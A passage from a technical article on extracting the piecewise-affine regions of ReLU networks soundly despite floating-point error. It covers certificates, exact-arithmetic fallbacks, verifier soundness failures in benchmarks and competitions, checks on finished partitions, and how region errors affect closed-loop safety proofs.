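yᵀb′ + max over the box of (aₖ − A′ᵀy)·x ≤ bₖ.

The first term bounds the combination of the other rows. The second bounds whatever part of aₖ·x that combination leaves over.

To prove that a row is needed, the program finds a point that violates only that row. Yu and Monniaux call this point an irredundancy witness. On the left half-line of the sliver network, the point x = 5e-8 violates x ≤ 0 and satisfies x ≤ δ. Both comparisons are exact in double precision, so the program keeps the facet that a tolerance of 1e-6 can lose, and the search continues to the other regions.

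Yu and Monniaux accept a witness only if it clears the tested boundary by more than the solver's threshold, 1e-7 by default. Otherwise, they use a rational solver to look for multipliers. They consider multipliers inefficient as a first test because most rows in their polyhedra are needed. But most rows in a network's regions are redundant, so multipliers should settle most tests there.

#### Interior

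A point p proves that a region has an interior if aᵢ·p < bᵢ for every row. Floating-point coordinates are exact fractions, so the centre of the largest ball found by the solver is a natural candidate for p. For the sliver, the centre is 5e-8, which lies strictly between 0 and 1e-7. The program can therefore keep the sliver and reject the phantom, which no radius threshold could do reliably.

### Rough multipliers and careful rounding

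The multipliers y do not have to be accurate, because the formulas hold for any non-negative y. An error in y leaves a remainder in r that exact multipliers would have cancelled, but the box limits its effect on the bound. The resulting bound is safe, meaning it holds however poor the solver's answer was.

A calculation with three significant decimal digits shows how this works. Let both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let the rows be

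- 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.25
- −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.51
- −7x₂ ≤ 0.4

The multipliers 1/3, 1 and 4/21 make the left side cancel completely, but a three-digit program stores them as 0.333, 1 and 0.19. It then computes:

1. r₁ = 3 · 0.333 − 1 = −0.001, with no rounding.
2. r₂ = 0.333 + 1 − 7 · 0.19. The sum 1.333 lies between the storable numbers 1.33 and 1.34, and the product is exactly 1.33, so r₂ is between 0 and 0.01.
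3. The left side is therefore at least −0.001 − 0.01 = −0.011 anywhere in the box.
4. On the right side, 1.25 · 0.333 = 0.41625 rounds up to 0.417. Subtracting 0.51 and adding 0.4 · 0.19 = 0.076 gives at most −0.017.

Since −0.011 is greater than −0.017, the region is empty.

If the second row ended in −0.50, the region would still be empty, but the right side would be −0.007 and the check would fail. The same rough multipliers, evaluated in fractions, give −0.004 on the left and −0.00775 on the right, which proves that the region is empty. If the check fails, a program can therefore repeat it in fractions before solving anything again.

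In double precision, the check can succeed even when the gap is far below any solver's tolerance. One example is the empty triangle x₁ ≥ a, x₂ ≥ b, x₁ + x₂ ≤ c, where a, b and c are the stored values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With all multipliers equal to 1, the constraints combine to 0 ≤ c − a − b, where the right side equals −2⁻⁵⁵. If the program subtracts a from c first, every step is exact and the check succeeds, although the gap is about 36 billion times smaller than a tolerance of 1e-6. If the program combines −a and −b first, upward rounding turns their sum into −c, so the right side becomes 0 and the check is inconclusive.

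A certificate proves something only about the rows it uses, so if those rows come from rounded matrix products, the proof does not apply to the ideal network. A program can instead store each coefficient as an interval, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up, and use the least favourable value in each check. For the neuron that combines equal inputs with weights 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, this gives a coefficient between 0 and 2⁻⁵⁴. The true value is 2⁻⁵⁵. Ordinary double precision returned 2⁻⁵⁴ without warning, whereas with the interval the program can detect that zero is possible and compute this row in fractions.

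### Exact ties

If the true value of an expression is zero, any interval that encloses it contains zero. More digits narrow the interval but do not determine the sign, unless every step happens to be exact. Degenerate networks produce many of these zeros, for example where two boundaries coincide.

In the system 3x₁ ≤ 0, 3x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the third row is redundant, and the multipliers that prove it are 1/3 and 1/3. No binary floating-point number equals 1/3, so floating-point multipliers always leave a remainder. All the right-hand sides are 0, so there is no slack to absorb it. The check therefore fails for every floating-point multiplier vector y, even if the program evaluates it in fractions. A proof requires the exact fraction 1/3, which the program obtains by solving the equations exactly.

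Flat regions cause the same difficulty. To prove that a non-empty region is flat, a program needs multipliers y with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb = 0, where at least one nonzero row of A has a positive multiplier. Every inequality with a positive multiplier then holds with equality throughout the region. An error in the last digit of one multiplier normally invalidates this proof.

### A fast filter with an exact fallback

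These checks lead to a program that does most of its work in floating point:

1. The solver proposes a point or multipliers.
2. The program checks them with outward rounding.
3. If the check is undecided, the program repeats it in fractions.
4. If it is still undecided, an exact solver takes over.

Programs for computational geometry use the same design, where the fast stage is called a floating-point filter. To decide which side of a line a point lies on, for example, a program computes a result in floating point and recomputes it exactly only if it is too close to zero to trust.

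The filter must be able to return "undecided", which the program must never treat as "empty" or "redundant". The running time depends on how many decisions reach the last two stages. When Yu and Monniaux replaced their floating-point solver with a rational one on random polyhedra, the program became much slower, even though it still removed redundant rows in floating point. The filter will probably also settle most decisions for ordinary trained networks, but a hand-built network with many coinciding boundaries will often need the exact solver.

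### Certified rounding for the running network

The certificates above remove extraction error. Execution error needs a separate proof that bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs. Four approaches exist or are under development, and they make different assumptions about the machine.

#### Intervals with directed rounding

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding can handle every operation in a ReLU network. To multiply two intervals, a program takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. A ReLU replaces negative endpoints with 0.

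Tsao and Talbot build a verifier called JET on these rules in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. JET treats each operation in the network as a constraint and uses it to narrow the interval of every variable involved. For x = y + z, it narrows the interval for x using y + z, and the interval for y using x − z. When the intervals stop narrowing, JET cuts the input box in half and tries the midpoint of each half as a counterexample. It reports a proof only if it has ruled out every box. If it can't rule out a box narrower than 1e-6, it answers "unknown".

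JET's intervals contain the ideal network's values, so its proofs apply to the ideal network. Szász and colleagues proved that such intervals can exclude the running network's result if the machine adds in a different order. JET's backward step can also exclude values that the running network takes. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ in single precision. Given a sum of 2²⁴ and one term of 2²⁴, the backward step computes 0 for the other term, but on the machine that term could have been 1.

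Directed rounding is also hard to use on current hardware. Tsao and Talbot note that PyTorch gives no control over the rounding direction on a GPU. The verifier PyRAT, which uses PyTorch for GPU computation, therefore guarantees sound rounding only on a CPU, where switching rounding modes is slow.

#### A margin for rounding

Murray's method for running networks adds a safety margin to a simple test. A Lipschitz certifier uses the margin m(x) by which the winning class beats a rival at input x, and a constant L that limits how fast this margin can change. If m(x) > Lε, no input within distance ε of x can make the rival win in exact arithmetic.

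Let E bound the rounding error of the margin at every input within that distance. The computed margin may be too high by E at x and too low by E at the nearby input. The rival therefore cannot win when the network runs in floating point if the computed margin at x exceeds Lε + 2E. E comes from the layer-by-layer analysis and overflow check in the section on execution error.

The constant L depends on the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches this factor from above. The usual method, power iteration, approaches it from below, which would make the test unsafe. The program runs in double precision and tracks its rounding error, and Murray proves that the result is never too small, so most of the exact arithmetic is unnecessary here too. It is orders of magnitude faster than the same calculation in fractions.

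In Murray's tests, the certifier rejected every certificate that a known counterexample refuted, and it took only milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. It lost little accuracy except on an object classifier, where measurements from a double-precision run of the network recovered most of the loss. ERAN, the only other public verifier that Murray found to be sound for floating-point networks of this size, certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers in single precision. The proof assistant Rocq has checked Murray's theorems, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program with no machine-checked proof.

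#### Verifying the code itself

A software verifier can analyse the C program that runs the network. The user writes the property as an assertion, and the verifier searches for floating-point inputs that violate it. This works especially well for small controllers, because their source code normally fixes the number formats and the order of operations.

Software verifiers are not ready to certify floating-point results. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference.

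The tools have improved in response to such tests. Most improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out. The second version, released in late 2025, had a more moderate effect.

#### Every order of addition

The γ bound covers every order of addition, but it can be much larger than the actual error. The Szeged group that proved the theorem about interval analysis is working on verifiers for this problem. Szász (2026) announced two of them, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, in the slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*.

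The slides give a double-precision version of the group's earlier example, the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1. A verifier that starts with 2⁵³ gets an interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4, which covers the result of every summation order, but one that adds the two ones first gets an interval that misses some results. According to Szász, the new verifiers can bound networks built to exploit this difference, and other verifiers can't. The slides do not explain the algorithm, and in February 2026 the group was still preparing the work for publication.

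### Wrong verdicts in practice

Verifiers do sometimes "prove" false statements, but the published tests rarely show whether rounding is to blame.

#### The JET experiment

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark whose answers are known in advance. Each problem encodes a logical formula as a network with one hidden layer, and a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Many verifiers first try to find a counterexample by attacking the network, which can hide errors in the stage that constructs proofs. Tsao and Talbot therefore switched these attacks off. Each run had a five-minute time limit.

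| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| αβ-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU (same result) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU (same result) | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong verdicts were false proofs of safety on the same two small problems. JET solved both correctly but timed out on the other seven, so its lack of errors is weak evidence of reliability. NeuralSAT and Marabou also made no errors and solved far more problems.

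Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong verdicts to rounding, but their experiment does not isolate it as the cause. They did not repeat the runs at higher precision or trace a false proof to a particular operation. Comparing PyRAT's CPU and GPU versions does not settle the cause either, because only the CPU version controls rounding, and it timed out on both of the problems that the GPU version got wrong.

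The design of SAT-ReLU offers another possible explanation. The network's second output is positive for every input containing a value other than 0 or 1, and at a counterexample it must be 0 or less. Because the network is continuous, this output is exactly 0 at any counterexample. A verifier could exclude such a point by rounding a bound slightly upwards, or by treating "at least 0" as "greater than 0", which is an ordinary programming error.

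Tsao and Talbot also compared Gurobi with an interval solver on a system of equations with sines and cosines. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the intervals that contain the true solution, but only by about 1e-14. The comparison shows that Gurobi's answers are approximate, but not that the errors would lead to a wrong verdict about a network.

#### Tolerances in the verification competition

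VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on shared problems. If one verifier reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample. In 2025 they found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepts counterexamples within 1e-6 of violating the property.

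| Verifier | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tolerance caused 433 accepted proofs to be scored as errors, 382 of them from SobolBox. Those proofs may still be correct, because a network's output can come within a millionth of a limit without crossing it. The scoring rule counted such near misses as counterexamples, much as an extraction program might accept points slightly outside a region.

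The organisers changed the rule the following year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that a tolerance can allow a counterexample to a problem that has none, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Under the new rule, the input must meet its constraints exactly. If the output, as computed by a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, also violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample can overturn another verifier's proof. If the output only comes within 1e-4 of violating the property, the verifier still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against other verifiers.

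The new rule makes results reproducible but does not remove the ambiguity, because the reference output comes from one running network while many verifiers analyze the ideal one. Very close to a limit, a proof about the ideal network and a counterexample on the reference machine can both be correct.

Under this rule, αβ-CROWN won with 3,164 solved problems and one incorrect result in the main track. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on a single benchmark of small text classifiers, and nnenum had 58, 54 of them on the same benchmark. The published counts combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples and do not separate errors by cause, so they cannot be used to measure how often rounding errors occur.

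#### Hidden counterexamples

Competitions also miss a verifier's false proof when nobody finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs while resisting the usual attacks everywhere else. The researchers know of 206 counterexamples in these networks that strong attacks failed to find, so any proof of safety for a problem with one of these counterexamples must be false.

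Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. For αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the cause was a wrong assumption in a shared library about how average-pooling layers move across an image, which the developers have since fixed. The 2023 version of Marabou failed on networks with tanh units and on vision transformers. Its developers suspected its interaction with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. No verifier reported a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks, the type that extraction programs usually handle.

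Zhou and colleagues found serious errors, but the one they could explain was not caused by rounding, so careful rounding alone would not have prevented it.

### Proofs that another program can check

A certificate can protect against both rounding and programming errors if an independent program checks it. Many verifiers split a problem by fixing neurons as active or inactive until each remaining case is a set of linear inequalities. If a case has no solution, multipliers y can prove it with the emptiness certificate above. The verifier can be fast, complicated and approximate, while the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each certificate holds. However, the checker must derive the inequalities from the network itself, because copying them from the verifier would also copy errors such as the one in average pooling.

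Software analysts already work this way with polyhedra. Yu and Monniaux wrote their solver to improve the Verified Polyhedra Library, whose developers chose a format that lets them certify each computed inequality with a list of multipliers. For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues describe verifiers that produce an independently checkable proof for each verdict. Each proof is specific to one verifier, so it cannot be used to test the others.

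The 2025 and 2026 competition reports list mandatory proofs of safety as a long-term goal, but for now a verifier can win without supplying one. Some developers use weaker safeguards. ACT, which competed in 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the bounds it has computed. This can expose wrong bounds, but passing the check doesn't prove that the bounds are right.

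## How can a finished partition be checked?

A user can test a finished partition without knowing about the program that made it. Checking region counts, volumes and random inputs is easy, but each of these checks misses certain errors. Matching facets exactly and testing the corners of every region takes more work, but together these two checks prove that the list of regions describes the ideal network throughout a bounded domain.

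### Counting the regions of one hidden layer

Take a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons whose boundaries are in general position. Its number of regions depends only on n and d:

N(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. *Binary binomial equivalence via hyperplane arrangements* (2026) credits this classical formula to Steiner and Schläfli. To see why it holds, add the n-th hyperplane last. The others cut it into N(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. So N(n, d) = N(n − 1, d) + N(n − 1, d − 1), and the sum of binomials follows this rule. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions.

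According to *On the Enumeration of a Certain Type of Hyperplane Arrangements* (2020), the number of bounded regions is C(n − 1, d), so the checker can compare this count as well.

Both formulas give too many regions if the boundaries are not in general position. For example, the five lines x = 0, x = 1, y = 0, y = 1 and x = y in *Hyperplane arrangements in CoCoA* (2018) form 12 regions, 2 of them bounded, but the formulas give 16 and 6. The package CountingChambers.jl, introduced in *Computing characteristic polynomials of hyperplane arrangements with symmetries* (2021), counts the regions of such arrangements in exact arithmetic. Its largest example, 511 hyperplanes in nine dimensions, took ten days on 42 processors. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even for one hidden layer, so a fast method for every arrangement is unlikely to exist.

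In a deeper network, the count still applies to the first layer. If a partition covers the whole input space, every first-layer region contains at least one region of the full network. A checker can therefore keep only the first-layer entries of each activation pattern and count the distinct results.

A program can also get the right count by accident. With the stored values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it might omit the real triangle and list the empty one opposite it, and still report seven regions.

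### Two small shortfalls in a published table

The small shortfalls already noted in the counts of Gaines and Bi are the only two among their twelve one-layer settings, which have widths of 4, 8 and 16 and two to five inputs. In the other ten, the mean equals the formula exactly and the standard deviation is zero. Both shortfalls occur at width 16:

| Inputs | Formula | Reported mean and standard deviation | Counts that would fit |
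|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 697 | 696.80 ± 0.45 | four networks with 697, one with 696 |
| 5 | 6,885 | 6,884.87 ± 0.35 | thirteen networks with 6,885, two with 6,884 |

The last column is an inference, since the paper does not discuss the shortfalls. The three-input row is consistent with five networks per setting, but the five-input mean cannot be an average of five whole numbers, so that row probably covers more than five networks.

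The average facet count in the table also gives a hint about the region missing from the three-input row. In general position, the arrangement has 1,936 facets, each shared by two regions, so a region has 5.5552 facets on average. This would round to 5.56, but the table gives 5.55. Losing one region with three facets in one of the five networks would leave the average at 5.5551, which still rounds to 5.56. Losing one with four facets would lower it to 5.5545, which rounds to 5.55. The missing region therefore probably had at least four facets, the number a tetrahedron has.

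A tetrahedron could be missing because it was too small for the solver to find, or because the trained network is not in general position. If four planes meet at a point, they leave no room for a tetrahedron between them. Two parallel planes would remove 15 regions and two coinciding planes would remove 121, so neither would explain the count.

Neither explanation is obviously right. Four planes meet at exactly one point only if their stored weights satisfy an exact equation, and a tetrahedron smaller than a solver's tolerance should be rare even among the 1,820 sets of four planes in such a network. Gaines and Bi published their models, so someone could settle the question by using fractions to compute the 4 × 4 determinant of the coefficients and constants for each set. The determinant is zero if the four planes meet at a point.

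### Why random inputs miss slivers

The most obvious test is to draw random inputs, find the listed region that contains each one, and compare the output of that region's affine map with the network's output. This quickly exposes large errors, such as the lost half-line in the sliver network. If n random inputs produce no failure, then with 95% confidence, failures occupy less than about 3/n of the domain.

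A sliver can easily fit into that remainder. On the domain from −1 to 1, the sliver of width 1e-7 takes up a fraction of 5e-8. The probability that at least one of a million uniform random inputs lands in it is

1 − (1 − 5e-8)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. A 95% chance of hitting it takes about 60 million inputs.

Sixty million evaluations of a small network are practical, but the number needed to hit a region grows rapidly if the region is small in several directions. With eight inputs between −1 and 1, a cube with sides of 0.001 fills about 4e-27 of the domain. The triangle formed by the stored values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has an area of 2⁻¹¹¹, or about 4e-34. Its interior contains no point with double-precision coordinates, so a sampler that draws doubles cannot hit it. Flat regions have no volume, and *Sampling-based Polytopic Trees for Approximate Optimal Control of Piecewise Affine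 Systems* (2018) notes that sampling cannot cover them.

Testing inputs near known boundaries is far more efficient than random sampling. A checker can start from a point on a reported facet and step outwards by 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 1e-15. From x = 0 in the sliver network, the step of 1e-8 lands inside the sliver, where the network outputs 0.1. A list without the sliver either has no region there or gives an output of 0 or 1. Fifteen evaluations replace millions of random ones, but the method only works from facets that the extraction program found.

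A partition can also be checked along whole line segments. Up to rounding error, ExactLine detects every sliver that a segment crosses, however thin. A segment is still likely to miss a region that is small in every direction.

Random testing has the advantage that the checker can use the running network directly. The checker must then allow for execution error and should compare outputs rather than activation patterns.

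### Matching facets

A sliver has very little volume, but its long sides are full-sized facets of the neighbouring regions. If the sliver is missing from the list, those facets have no listed region on their other side. A checker can find them by testing whether each facet not on the domain's boundary is also a facet of exactly one other region, on the opposite side.

In the sliver network, a list without the sliver contains the regions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ δ, so the facets at 0 and δ are both unmatched. The test finds the hole however small δ is, and the unmatched facets show where it is.

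#### Why matching proves coverage

Yu and Monniaux warn that their final check for facets without a neighbour proves coverage only if the regions do not overlap. There is no need to assume this if some point also lies inside one region and in no other. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub, 2026) states the result for cones that fill the whole space, where every facet must belong to exactly two cones, one on each side.

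Their paper proves a more general version by following a moving point, and the argument carries over to a bounded convex domain:

1. Start at a point that lies inside exactly one region, and move towards any other point inside the domain. Bend the path slightly where necessary so that it crosses facets only in their interiors and avoids all corners and edges.
2. The number of regions that contain the moving point can change only where the path crosses a facet.
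3. Each time the point leaves a region through a facet, it enters the region with the matching facet. The number therefore stays at one.
4. Any remaining point, such as a corner, has covered points arbitrarily close to it. There are finitely many regions and each is closed, so one of them contains that point too.

The regions therefore cover the domain and overlap only on their boundaries. The starting point is essential because matched facets alone don't prove this. An empty list has no unmatched facets, and neither does a list that combines two different partitions of the same domain, even though it covers everything twice.

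Allamigeon and colleagues also relax the conditions. If every facet belongs to an even number of pieces and the starting point lies in an odd number, then almost every point lies in an odd number of pieces, and so in at least one. This proves coverage but allows the pieces to overlap.

#### What the checker has to recompute

A checker must match facets exactly. With a tolerance of 1e-6, it would pair a facet at x = 0 with one at x = 1e-7 and miss the hole between them. In rational arithmetic, it can match facets exactly by comparing their corners as fractions.

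If the list includes activation patterns, a checker can recompute the inequalities from the weights and avoid comparing corners. On a neuron's boundary, later preactivations are the same whether the neuron is active or inactive, so the regions on either side share the same facet. In the generic, supertransversal networks that Masden describes, the checker flips the state of the neuron that defines the facet and checks whether the resulting pattern is in the list. Where boundaries coincide, it has to flip every neuron whose boundary contains the facet.

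The checker should require a redundancy certificate for every discarded row instead of relying on the extraction program's own list of facets. If the program wrongly discarded a row as redundant, that facet is missing from the list and the checker has nothing to match. On the left half-line of the sliver network, no valid certificate exists for discarding x ≤ 0, so this check exposes the error.

Partitions with merged regions need more work, because one long facet may border several shorter ones. The checker can first cut the long facet into pieces that match the shorter ones, or it can use volumes instead.

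### Comparing the affine maps

Facet matching does not check outputs. The merged list from the sliver network passes because its two regions share the facet at x = 0, even though the output defined by the list jumps from 0 to 1 there.

A ReLU network is continuous, so neighbouring maps must agree on their shared facet. Let the maps be A₁x + c₁ and A₂x + c₂, and let the facet lie on a·x = b. The maps agree there exactly when some vector v satisfies

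A₁ − A₂ = v·aᵀ and c₁ − c₂ = −b·v.

The difference between the outputs stays at zero along every direction within the facet, so A₁ − A₂ must send each of these directions to zero. Each row of A₁ − A₂ is therefore a multiple of aᵀ, where a is the facet's normal, so A₁ − A₂ has rank at most one.

The layer formulas give the same result. Flipping one neuron changes one diagonal entry of one matrix D, so the overall product changes by a column from the later layers multiplied by a row from the earlier ones. That row contains the neuron's coefficients a.

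In the three-neuron network worked by hand in the first section, the regions 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0 meet at x₁ = 1. Their matrices are (2 0) and (0 0), and their constants are −1 and 1. Both equations hold with a = (1, 0), b = 1 and v = 2. In the merged list, both matrices are 0, so v = 0. The constants should then be equal, but they are 0 and 1.

This check misses any error that leaves the extracted function continuous. For example, a program that omits the output bias shifts every map by the same amount, so neighbouring maps still agree on their shared boundaries. The check also can't test a list with a single region, because there are no neighbours to compare.

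#### Testing the corners

A stronger test evaluates the ideal network in fractions at every corner of a bounded region. Suppose no neuron has a positive preactivation at one corner and a negative one at another. First-layer preactivations are affine, so each keeps its sign throughout the region, and the first layer's outputs are affine there too. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn, so the whole network is affine on the region. If the stored map gives the correct output at every corner, it is therefore correct throughout the region.

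If a program assigns an output of 0 to the whole interval from −1 to 1 in the sliver network, its partition fails this test because the first neuron's preactivation changes sign, from −1 at the left endpoint to 1 at the right.

The test needs a complete list of corners, and the method of Allamigeon and colleagues certifies that a list is complete. Their checker uses exact arithmetic and is typically 1.5 to more than 5 times faster than computing the corners with lrslib. They proved the checker correct in the proof assistant Rocq, except for a few results that they proved on paper, including the covering theorem.

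### Adding up the volumes

If the regions lie inside the domain, do not overlap, and have volumes that add up exactly to the domain's volume, they cover the domain, because any uncovered part would contain a small ball within the domain and so have positive volume.

This check works for merged partitions and decision trees because it does not require facets to match one to one. It needs a separate proof that the regions don't overlap, since a hole and an overlap of equal volume cancel. Any two leaves of a tree lie on opposite sides of some test, so their polyhedra cannot overlap if each includes all the tests on its path.

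Double precision is enough to detect the missing sliver, since the total falls short by 5e-8 of the domain. The missing triangle would change the area of a unit square by 4e-34, which only exact arithmetic can detect. A program can compute exact volumes by cutting each region into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and evaluating one determinant per simplex. The number of simplices can grow rapidly with the number of inputs.

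### Checks that together prove coverage

The sliver network on the interval from −1 to 1 has three regions. The table lists five faulty partitions of it and the checks that detect each fault, assuming exact arithmetic in all columns except the last.

| Faulty list | Region count | Facet matching | Agreement of maps | Corner test | Volume | A million random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliver missing | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 5% chance |
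| Two regions that meet at 0 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 5% chance |
| One region with output 0 | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Phantom added to the real regions | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Phantom in place of the sliver | no | yes | no | no | yes | 5% chance |

The region count detects faults well here only because the network has one hidden layer. For a deeper network, facet matching and the corner test together detect every fault in the table except an additional phantom region. The checker can remove phantom regions by requiring an interior point for each region.

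For a bounded convex domain with rational corners, a complete proof in rational arithmetic therefore has four parts:

1. Every region lies inside the domain and has an interior point.
2. Every facet lies on the domain's boundary or matches exactly one facet of another region, on the opposite side.
3. One chosen point lies inside exactly one region and in no other.
4. At the corners of each region, no neuron's preactivation takes both signs, and the stored map gives the ideal network's output.

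Parts 1 to 3 prove that the regions cover the domain without overlapping, and part 4 proves that their maps are correct for the ideal network.

A program can also guarantee coverage while it builds the partition. In *Implicit discretization of PID-like sliding-mode control with third-order output accuracy* (2026), a verifier for a controller starts with squares that cover the domain. It either accepts a rectangle or splits it into two closed halves at an exact rational midpoint, so the accepted and pending rectangles always cover the domain. If any are still pending after 200,000 evaluations, the run is inconclusive. A tree builder can give the same guarantee if it stores its tests as fractions and discards a branch only after proving it empty.

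## When do small mismatches break a closed-loop safety proof?

In a feedback loop, the controller's output affects its next input, so an error at one step can carry into later steps. A partition with small errors can still support a valid safety proof if the proof tolerates every control error up to some size and the mismatch is smaller than that. Without that margin, or when the controller picks one of several separate actions, an error in the last digit can invalidate the proof.

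### How a proof uses the regions

If the plant (the system under control) is also piecewise affine, the next state x⁺ is an affine function of the current state x on each region of a combined partition. To prove that a set is invariant, a program checks, region by region, that every x in the set has its x⁺ in the set. Vincent and Schwager compute forward reachable sets in a similar way, as the union of the images of all regions.

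The sliver network f shows how a faulty list can invalidate such a proof. For the system x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.8f(x), the interval from −1 to 1 is not invariant, because f(1) = 1 and so x = 1 leads to 1.3. If the extraction program loses everything beyond x = 0, it checks only the states from −1 to 0. There f is 0 and the next states lie between −0.5 and 0, so every check succeeds and the program wrongly reports that the whole interval is invariant.

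A phantom region normally causes only a false alarm. For x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.4f(x), the interval is invariant because the next state never exceeds 0.9. But at x = −9e-7 the phantom region's map gives 10 instead of 0, so the program may compute a next state of about 4 and report a violation.

#### When a missing region does no harm

This asymmetry holds for proofs that search for bad states and find none. It changes when a program collects good states, as Vincent and Schwager do for regions of attraction:

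1. In each region with map Cx + d, they solve x = Cx + d for an equilibrium. They keep it if it lies inside the region and all eigenvalues of C are smaller than 1 in magnitude.
2. Around a stable equilibrium, they build a small polyhedron of states that converge to it.
3. They add every state whose next state lies in the set found so far, and repeat.

A missing region adds no states in step 3, so the result is smaller than it could be, but every state in the result still converges. In the runway example, the two regions of attraction consist of 13,805 polyhedra after 51 steps. Some are too small to draw, and losing a few of those would shrink the regions of attraction only slightly.

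The speed-up is also safe, because an error in it can only make the computed region of attraction smaller. If the system's map is a homeomorphism (continuous, with a continuous inverse), the program only has to explore regions connected to the set it already has. For a learned oscillator, this cut the number of regions from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one. The program tests for a homeomorphism by comparing the signs of certain determinants across all regions, so a missing region could make the test pass wrongly. The program would then skip disconnected parts of the region of attraction.

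The same backward calculation becomes risky when it searches for unsafe inputs. Vincent and Schwager tested four ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. These networks should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks, the program found a violation in 0.01 seconds and stopped, since one genuine region is enough to establish a violation. For the other two, it reported "safe" after 20 and 32 seconds, a verdict that depends on the whole list of regions.

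#### When a phantom region does harm

A phantom region can invalidate a proof that only needs some suitable control input to exist. One such proof shows that a set is control-invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, at least one input keeps the system in the set. Vincent and Schwager computed a control-invariant set for a learned pendulum model with 217 regions in the joint space of states and inputs.

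Suppose a phantom region in the joint space of states and inputs requires u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 1e-7, with no condition on the state. No input satisfies both, but with a tolerance of 1e-6 the program accepts u = 0 for every state. Projecting this region onto the states then gives the entire domain. If the phantom's map gives a safe next state where the true map does not, the program treats some states as safe even though no input can keep them safe. With ordinary weights, the two maps differ very little at u = 0, so the danger is greatest for steep networks and for proofs without a margin.

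Phantoms also matter if engineers deploy the extracted list in place of the network, because the controller must then look up the region that contains the current state. In the second example above, a lookup routine with a tolerance of 1e-6 may choose the phantom at x = −9e-7 and send the state to 4. An exact verifier would have skipped the phantom as empty, so its proof would not cover this behaviour. Engineers can prevent this by deleting every region without a certified interior point before deployment.

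### Control error as a disturbance

A standard way to handle small errors in control theory is to treat them as a disturbance that can take any value up to a known size. The plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u shows how much depends on the controller. Without control, its state grows by 20% per step. The safe set is again the interval from −1 to 1. With a control error e, the plant receives u + e.

With u = −0.7x, the next state is 0.5x + e. Since 0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the state stays in [−1, 1] for any error of magnitude up to 0.5. This holds at every later step, even if the error changes. The limit is sharp, because an error of 0.51 at x = 1 gives a next state of 1.01.

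With u = −0.2x, the next state is x + e. Without errors, the state never changes, so the interval is invariant and an exact verifier correctly confirms it. But at x = 1, any positive error pushes the state out of the interval. Errors also add up, so a constant error of 1e-6 moves the state from 0 to 1 in a million steps, or just under three hours at 100 steps per second. A simulation of a few minutes would show nothing unusual. With the same error, the state under the first controller settles at 2e-6.

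When there is no margin, rounding a stored weight can determine whether the interval is invariant. With exact weights, the second controller gives x⁺ = x, and so does u = −0.3x for the plant x⁺ = 1.3x + u. The double-precision value of 0.2 is slightly too large, so the stored version of the second controller moves the state inwards by about 1e-17 per step and the interval stays invariant. The double-precision value of 0.3 is slightly too small, so the stored version of u = −0.3x moves the state outwards from x = 1.

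#### The margin rule

The general rule follows from the triangle inequality. At any state, let p be the output of the extracted partition, q that of the ideal network and r that of the running network. Then

|r − p| ≤ |q − p| + |r − q| ≤ E₁ + E₂,

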